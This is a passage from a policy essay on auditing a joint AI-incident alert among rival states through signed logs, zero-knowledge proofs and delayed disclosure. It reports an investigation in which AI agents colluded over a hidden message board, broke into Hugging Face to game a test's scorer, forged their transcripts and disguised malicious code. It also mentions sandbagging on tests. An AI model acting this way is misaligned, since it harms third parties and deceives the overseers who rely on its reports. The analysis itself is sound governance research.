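A and C can expose this by comparing the signed fingerprints they have received. If they hold different fingerprints for a log of the same length, the two signatures together prove that the operator cheated, and the operator can't deny having signed them. If the lengths differ, A and C can ask the operator to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which it won't be able to do.

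This works only if somebody makes the comparison. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that users pass on each signed fingerprint as soon as they receive it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular fingerprint can tamper with the lines it covers. Google expects users of such logs to run the short checks themselves and a few dedicated auditors to download the whole log when a full audit is needed. Each of the three states could easily do both.

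Rivals can compare fingerprints safely because a fingerprint reveals nothing about the scores. A common type is 64 characters long, so an official could read it out in a minute or two over a line like the one between Washington and Beijing. The operator could also publish it where everyone will see the same copy. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests publishing commitments in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette.

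### Replaying a machine's work

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses logs to catch faulty machines. Every machine records the messages it sends and receives. When two machines exchange a message, each gets a signed fingerprint from the other as a receipt, so neither can later leave the exchange out of its log. Other machines act as witnesses. A witness loads a snapshot of the audited machine's earlier state into a correct copy of the program, feeds in the recorded inputs, and compares the outputs with those in the log. If they differ, the log is evidence against the machine, and anyone can repeat the test.

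In one experiment with a shared email system, three machines that stored the main copies of an item reported that it didn't exist. The system exposed them after their first false answer. This checking, with five witnesses per machine, raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

PeerReview never exposes a machine as faulty if it followed the program. A machine that fails to respond comes under suspicion, but only until it responds. That might suit states better than a protocol under which the silent party is held at fault, because if a cut cable kept B from responding, B could still clear itself later. The other states would stop dealing with B until it responded.

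Replay requires a program that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the program uses random numbers, the machine has to record the seed, the starting value that generates them. In a hidden-input system, giving the seed to a witness could reveal the secret input. When B entered 6, it split the number into 13, 40 and 53 and sent the 53 to C. If C acted as a witness and received the seed for the 13 and the 40, it could add all three numbers, subtract 100 and get 6.

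Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving sensitive parts of a system out of the replay because any machine may inspect what is replayed. In a joint alert, the sensitive part is the calculation the states most want to check, so they need zero-knowledge proofs for it. They could still replay the software that runs the bulletin board, which handles receipts and deadlines but no scores. Replaying an AI agent that caused an incident would be harder, since agents often choose words at random and use websites that change.

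Five years later, Haeberlen, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Verification Protocols*, looked for a way to check a machine without revealing its secrets. They noticed that the machines it exchanges messages with already have some information about what it did. Each can check the part it has, and together the checks cover everything the other machines could observe. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Private and Verifiable Interdomain Routing Decisions*, applied the idea to the networks that make up the internet. A network can let its neighbours check its choice of route without revealing its routing policy.

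Hospitals in B could play a similar role, since each knows what it reported to B's regulator. If the regulator put the week's reports into a hash tree and published the top fingerprint, each hospital could demand a short proof that its own report was included, without seeing anyone else's. A hospital whose report was missing could publish its receipt, if it was willing to take the risk. But the general protocols from 2012 assume that the participants don't collude, and a public hospital in B may have little choice but to collude with the regulator.

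### Court orders that nobody may read

American judges often seal orders that make technology companies hand over users' data, so that suspects don't find out. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement. The seals are meant to be temporary, but courts forget about many of them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a scheme for these orders. The judge posts a commitment to the order along with the seal's expiry date, and the police and the company each prove that their own commitments match the order.

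Each proof is 287 bytes long. On a 16-core computer, making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took between a few milliseconds and a third of a second. The slowest proofs show that a request matches one of 1,000 orders without revealing which.

Adding up figures from 300 judges for the courts' joint statistics took nearly eight minutes when every judge took part directly. When each judge instead split their figure into pieces for twelve appeal courts, adding up 1,000 figures took less than 20 seconds, not counting the time to collect the pieces. Other calculations, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders, took much longer, up to tens of minutes in the larger tests. All the tests used random data, and one computer simulated every participant. A real network would be slower, but three states that submit a few entries a week would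 need far less computing.

The human side would be harder to copy. The police and the company each see what the other does, and either can report a violation to the judge. If they collude, they can post nothing or post a false but consistent account. The paper leaves that case to the judge who later sees the data as trial evidence. A company in B that wants to hide a failure and a regulator that would rather not know about it have a similar reason to stay silent, and no such judge would later see the data.

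### Proof that the rule came first

A decision-maker can invent a rule afterwards to justify a decision. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose separate commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, followed by a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, applied to those inputs, gives that outcome. People affected by the decision can then check that the same rule applied to everyone and that nobody chose it with them in mind, even if the rule is secret.

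In the joint alert, the rule is public, and the log shows that the states signed it on Monday, before anyone had entered a score. A human custodian might become a little stricter after an embarrassing miss without realizing it, whereas the log would reveal any change to the rule.

Tax authorities keep some of their rules secret because cheats would exploit them, and the states may want to keep their consistency checks secret for the same reason. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) presents a record-keeping system for cases where both the data and the rules are secret. It allows public audits and prevents anyone from backdating a record. But somebody would have to write the secret checks and would know how to get around them, so the states would still be trusting a person with a secret, though a smaller one than their incident data.

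The same tools can make a random draw fair. If B alone drew the weeks for inspection, it could redraw until it got weeks it liked. Instead, each state could commit to a number in the log and reveal it only after all three commitments were logged. If A chose 40, B 17 and C 23, the total would be 80. Subtracting 52, the number of weeks in the year, leaves 28, so the inspectors would check week 28. If at least one state picks its number at random and keeps it secret until all three have committed, the others can't steer the result.

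But if A and C open first, B can calculate that week 28 is coming up and refuse to open its own commitment. Everyone would see the refusal, but they couldn't tell whether B had lost the random number that opens the commitment or had lied in week 28. Kroll and colleagues note that an authority could assume the worst in such a case. For inspections, a gentler rule may be enough, under which A and C choose the week whenever B doesn't open its commitment.

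### What would still take a person

The log shows whether B's entry arrived before the deadline and which version of the rule applied that week. A custodian may forget these details, so the log is better evidence than anyone's memory. It also shows that nobody has altered the entries since, and the proof in line 816 shows that "no alert" follows from them.

An audit log can't establish that B's figure of 6 was true. According to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, technology alone can't force a log to match events. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly remove or change it afterwards. The agents that falsified logs at Hugging Face in July 2026 could still have written false lines before anyone signed them.

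The log also cannot show that 15 was a sensible threshold. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which each user declares how much space to contribute. If the rules allow a contribution of zero, a user can take space and offer none without breaking a rule, so no audit will catch them. A state that never asks its companies about incidents and enters 0 every week is in the same position. If the rules required weekly reports from a fixed list of institutions, the log would at least show when a state was missing any of them.

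The custodian could also have asked B's analyst why the score was 6. The log might hold a partial substitute, a commitment to a short note explaining the score, which the analyst submits at the same time. Nobody else could read the note, but the analyst couldn't replace it with a better one later. A minister who ordered the score changed could also dictate a respectable reason for the new one. But if B's first score that Friday was an 8, the note behind line 813 explains an 8 and the note behind line 815 explains a 6, and B would have to reconcile them if anyone opened both.

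A log may not contain the answer to a new question, because it contains only what its designers thought to record. Even when B's committed records contain the answer, only B can prove it. In the court system, a member of the public can send the police a new question about a past request, and if the police refuse to answer, a judge decides whether they must. The three states would need someone with the same power to decide whether B must answer.

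### What the timestamps give away

A log that hides every score still shows when each state acted. Suppose A has learned over the years that B files late in 60% of the weeks when it has a serious incident and in 5% of other weeks. If B has a serious incident in 4% of all weeks, a late entry raises the probability of one to

0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 33%.

A has learned quite a lot about B from a timestamp.

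Courts have this problem too. In a district with little crime, revealing that a local judge has approved surveillance could warn the only gang there. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* suggests signatures that show only that some judge in a larger group signed. This could work with about 900 federal judges, but it would be almost useless among three states. State A knows which entries are its own, so it would know that every other entry came from B or C, and if there were only two states, it would know exactly who signed each entry.

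The length of an entry can also reveal that a state had a bad week, since more records make a longer entry. The states could prevent this by padding every entry to the same length, and hide the timing by having their computers file automatically at the same minute every Friday. Emergency runs are harder to disguise. If B asks for one at three in the morning, its rivals will assume something serious has happened there.

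Withdrawals such as line 815 are easier to hide. Every state could file twice each Friday, at 10:00 and at 16:30, and normally enter the same score both times. Because each commitment includes a fresh random number, the two would look unrelated even when the score hadn't changed, so B's rivals could no longer tell that it had replaced its score. A would also lose its only visible hint that a minister might have interfered, but the treaty could let A challenge B to prove that its two commitments for that week contain the same score. This is one of the proofs that took only milliseconds to check in the court system. If B had changed an 8 to a 6, it couldn't give that proof and would have to explain why, even if it had only corrected a typing error.

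## Does disclosure after the event restore accountability?

The simplest way to find out whether B changed an 8 to a 6 that Friday afternoon is to open both commitments. A treaty could keep every score hidden while the program computes the alert, and let someone read part of the material later if the alert turns out to be wrong. That reader could question B's analyst and judge the answers, as a custodian could. The states would have to agree on what to open, who may read it, when, and who decides.

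### How much to open

| What the states open | What a reader learns about the missed alert | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| B's final score | B entered 6 | A can infer that C entered 0 or 1 |
| B's withdrawn score | Whether B had first entered another number, such as 8 | Little, if the final score is already open |
| All three scores | They were 7, 6 and 1, one point short of the threshold | How serious each state thought its week was |
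| B's incident records | Four hospitals, 30 hours and diverted ambulances, which make 8 under the scoring rule | Weaknesses in B's hospital networks, and how B watches them |
| All three states' records | Whether A and C scored correctly too, and whether the incidents had a common cause | Everything the system was supposed to hide |

Opening B's final score takes little work, but it proves only that B entered 6. Showing that 6 was wrong would require B's records. Opening the score also reveals information about C, which has nothing to do with the dispute. A already knows that B and C together entered at most 7, so it would learn that C entered at most 1. C should therefore have a say before B opens its score.

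Disclosing the withdrawn score may offer the best balance between accountability and secrecy. If the score was an 8, B has to explain the change, without any hospital being named. But disclosure helps only if the analyst submitted a score before the minister stepped in.

The risk also depends on who reads the records and when. B's parliament could read them within a week without sending anything abroad, though A might not believe its findings. After a year, B should have repaired its hospital networks and might let officials from A and C read the same records. Some secrets, such as an informant's identity, stay sensitive for longer.

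The decision to open a file could be made by B, by a vote of the three states or by a tribunal, or the file could open automatically on a set date. The states could lock the file with sealed keys that several parties must combine, so that no government could open or withhold it alone.

### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the fullest recent example of outsiders reading an AI company's records after an incident.

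OpenAI had the most evidence to examine. Its technical report drew on OpenAI's own monitoring alerts, server records and agent transcripts, and the company had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings. The report traced the attack from login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online through to commands that agents ran on 41 worker processes in Hugging Face's production systems.

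*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that three outside investigators spent on OpenAI's premises. Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They interviewed nine researchers but couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

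OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether the deletions mattered. They wrote that, apart from the gaps they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

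| Visit | Material | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the agents' full message board late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Mostly the same material, with more time | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity connected with the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Agents had forged parts of some transcripts |

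On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, and in a larger test of its own it could trace roughly 30%. It then collected a much fuller set of data. On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely author.

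Most of what had happened could now be reconstructed. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

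VOA relayed a press report that the agents had falsified logs to conceal what they were doing. An agent's transcript records each command it runs and the output that comes back. According to the investigators, the agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries, and all those the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot.

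In the cases examined, the agents forged transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them and fail the agents for cheating, not because they wanted to deceive people. OpenAI hadn't built such a check. Some agents did give malicious code harmless-looking descriptions when they sent it to Hugging Face. But a government that read only "falsified logs" would probably have imagined a cover-up, and it took people with access to the agents' reasoning to correct that impression.

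Several things remained uncertain. The investigators couldn't rule out cleverer forgeries, which would be designed to be harder to detect. System resets had wiped an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained rights that might have let them edit it. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

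### Following up on an odd result

The seven questions already included whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, but the first search for deception missed the forged commands. The investigators came across the commands while following up on the results of that search, and only then designed a search for tampering and ran it on every transcript.

Zero-knowledge proofs would make it harder for A's experts to follow up on B's records in this way, because a proof returns an answer without the surrounding text. The experts might also misunderstand the answer. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word PHASEONE in the agents' messages meant a stage in a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. A proof that counted how often the word appeared would have given them a correct number that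 they couldn't interpret.

A reader can also ask people what they knew at the time. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents using an internal store of software packages as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

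Suppose American analysts had scored that June week for a joint alert. A score of 2 might have honestly reflected what OpenAI's staff believed but still been careless given what their records contained. A later reader who saw only the records would be tempted to call it a lie. To judge the score fairly, someone would have to ask the staff why they let the test continue, but that question was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

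It also took two sets of records to identify the attacker. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after its break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. A hidden-input system might have matched the credentials earlier without either company reading the other's files, but only if someone had thought to include stolen credentials in the data.

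### Too late for a false alert

The independent findings appeared 44 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months. In the week of the false alert, A broke into C's servers because it thought they were spreading an attack. A government that believes an attack is spreading won't wait for a panel to report.

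Some disclosure can be much faster. A had entered 5 that week, and the total had reached 15. If C had opened its score of 2 as soon as the alert arrived, A could have worked out that B must have entered at least 8. A might still have feared that C had entered 2 to hide something worse, but it would have known to telephone B before attacking C. Such a disclosure leaks B's score without B's consent, so the treaty would have to allow it in advance.

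The states could therefore open the scores within an hour and the records later. METR has a similar idea for companies, in which the public gets the basic facts from a narrower first investigation before the full one is ready.

Disclosure after A has attacked cannot undo the damage to C's servers, but it can help a tribunal decide whether A's fear was reasonable. A's officials may also ask for more evidence before they act if they know somebody will read their files afterwards. That is a weak restraint on people who believe they are under attack, and the rule that alerts are only advisory probably restrains them more.

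### Will an analyst still write down an 8?

The prospect of disclosure could also make the entries worse. It may deter B's minister from changing the 8, as intended, but it may also lead an honest analyst to put less in the file because it may one day reach A.

Governments have seen that disclosure can hurt the country that makes it. On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, to the World Health Organization. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to detect new variants quickly.

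The same concern affects investigators, who have a reason to be lenient if they need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. This influenced their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Civil aviation has dealt with this problem for decades through Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international flight. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but they must do so separately. They cannot obtain the investigators' witness statements or cockpit recordings unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it would do to future investigations.

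The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can see the evidence, suggest lines of questioning and comment on the draft report. In a joint alert system, A and C could send representatives to an investigation led by B. They could ask new questions, and B would keep control of its files.

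When the accused state leads the investigation, other states may reject its findings. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation, and its report attributed the shooting to an operator's error. Ukraine and Canada, which had both lost citizens, dismissed the report as incomplete.

The best-known figures on whether protection increases reporting come from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept aviation staff's reports confidential and exempted staff from punishment if they promptly reported their own mistakes, except in cases such as gross negligence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, counted about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection alone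 can't explain the increase.

Who receives the reports also seems to matter. When the American aviation regulator first collected them in 1975, pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year because it had no power to punish them. In both countries, though, the reports came from individuals who feared for their jobs. A government that hides an incident is more likely to fear embarrassment or retaliation, and no regulator can grant it immunity from those.

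Confidentiality also does little if companies have no duty to report. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that neither American nor Chinese companies currently provide the information that a channel between the two countries would need.

Annex 13 fits poorly with accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires that consequences be possible. After an air crash, the police can interview the witnesses, so a prosecution can go ahead without the protected statements. But A has no other source for B's files. If the treaty barred the compensation fund from using anything the investigators had read, B could escape paying by cooperating with them. A better rule might protect what people said but not the facts. The fund could then use the finding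 that B's records yield an 8, but not the interview in which B's analyst explained why she entered a 6.

### Vetoes, lost keys and unrepresentative cases

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders that autumn but kept this secret, so the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, had to finish its report without them. Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, mainly because the new government had little reason to protect the old one. A second investigation then concluded that the crew had flown on a constant compass heading for about five hours without noticing they were off course.

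B could do the same with its incident records if it had the only key. If the three states shared the keys, they would face the same choice as in the computation. Requiring all three keys would give B a veto, and requiring any two would let A and C read B's files whenever they liked. It would help to add a fourth key holder from a neutral country and require any three of the four keys. A and C could then open a file without B only if the neutral holder agreed, and the file could still be opened if one key were lost. B would have to deposit a locked copy abroad, since otherwise it could delete the file.

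The neutral party couldn't read anything alone, but B would have to trust it not to side with A and C. If rivals could easily find a party they all trusted that much, they might have chosen a custodian in the first place. They may find it easier to agree on a neutral party than on a custodian, because the neutral party would act rarely and only with two of the states.

Opening files after the event may give a misleading picture if the states open mostly the embarrassing ones. Suppose B's score was wrong in five weeks out of 100. A and C open four of those five, because newspapers had reported the incidents, and two of the other 95. The public hears about six weeks, and B was wrong in four of them, so an error rate of 5% looks like 67%. If B chose the weeks, it would open the ones in which it was right. The states could correct for both biases by also opening some weeks at random. Opening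 a randomly chosen week would not imply an accusation, and officials would get used to the procedure before a crisis.

### Inspectors with other employers

A human panel could follow up on odd results and judge B's explanations, but its members might also work for somebody else. In April 1991 the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts, and it depended heavily on American intelligence and equipment.

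Iraq hid weapons material and documents from UNSCOM's inspectors. In the mid-1990s the inspectors began recording the Iraqi security services' radio traffic to find out how. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also valuable to a government that wanted to overthrow him. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the US government had used the operation for its own purposes. That March, Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM.

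By then the inspectors had left Iraq. The United States and Britain had bombed the country in December 1998, and their targets included the security services the inspectors had eavesdropped on. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and it was partly right. It never let UNSCOM back in. UNSCOM's successor hired its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence without getting any in return.

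A panel for the joint alert could be given much less information that it could steal. It might read one state's file from one week, in a room in B, without bringing any equipment. OpenAI took similar precautions with its visitors, who worked on its premises and received their draft from the company afterwards. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version contained more than 100.

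Such precautions make the reading less reliable. Wijk and colleagues left without some examples they had meant to collect, and they no longer remember all the searches they ran on the first visit. A panel could reduce this problem by leaving its notes with B under a joint seal so it could consult them later.

The panel would need money too. In six days, the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US federal centre for testing AI at $15 million, so one investigation on that scale would use almost 3% of it.

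### An AI model as the reader

An AI model could read far more than a panel could. Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* that a capable model could act as the trusted third party in tasks too large or complex for cryptographic protocols. The model would keep no memory of a case, and strict rules would control what information goes in and comes out.

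For the joint alert, the model would run inside trusted hardware, read all three states' raw records and release only a verdict. Like a custodian, it might detect that a 6 is odd for a week when four hospitals lost their computers. It could also send B a follow-up question, though the question might reveal what A and C had submitted.

Rivals might be able to agree on the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealed devices for AI chips because a body that all major powers would trust is hard to find. Anyone could inspect the design, the device would erase its secrets if tampered with, and a group of states could jointly set its rules. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is feasible but say several technical problems remain.

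The investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of how an AI reader performs. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They couldn't have done the work in the time they had without it. But one AI analyst missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

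The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

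They caught the errors they did because they could read the transcripts themselves. Nobody could read the transcripts of a model in sealed hardware. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the states could not count them in real cases.

B could also word its records to mislead the model. If B has its own copy, which it would want for inspection, it can try hundreds of descriptions of the same outage until the copy finds nothing serious. The developer could prevent this by keeping the model secret, but then all the states would have to trust the developer. Alternatively, the states could approve several models and choose one by lot after everyone has committed to their records, so that B would have to fool all of them.

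Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept a verdict from the other's model. Tests might not reassure them. Petrie and colleagues describe designing tests that still work on a model trained to underperform on them as a very difficult open problem. A model with a hidden bias towards one state could similarly pass its tests and then favour that state in a case that mattered.

Each state could instead nominate a model, and the majority would decide. If each of the three models were wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong in 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The real improvement would probably be smaller, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the models from A and B each favoured their own side, C's model would decide every dispute between them.

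Neither a model nor a protocol can be held accountable for a wrong verdict. The model's developer could be held accountable for a defect, but a verdict that the outage in B was minor might be a defensible judgement rather than a defect. That leaves the officials who approved the model, who could reasonably have to explain why they chose it, how they tested it and whether anyone could overrule it. Overruling it may be difficult in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An official who receives a verdict without reasons would have even less basis for challenging it.

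The hardware could keep the records and the model's written reasoning in a locked file, which a human panel could open after a serious failure. The reasoning might not show how the model reached its verdict, but the panel could compare it with the records and question the officials who chose the model. B would then have to accept that people might one day read its data.
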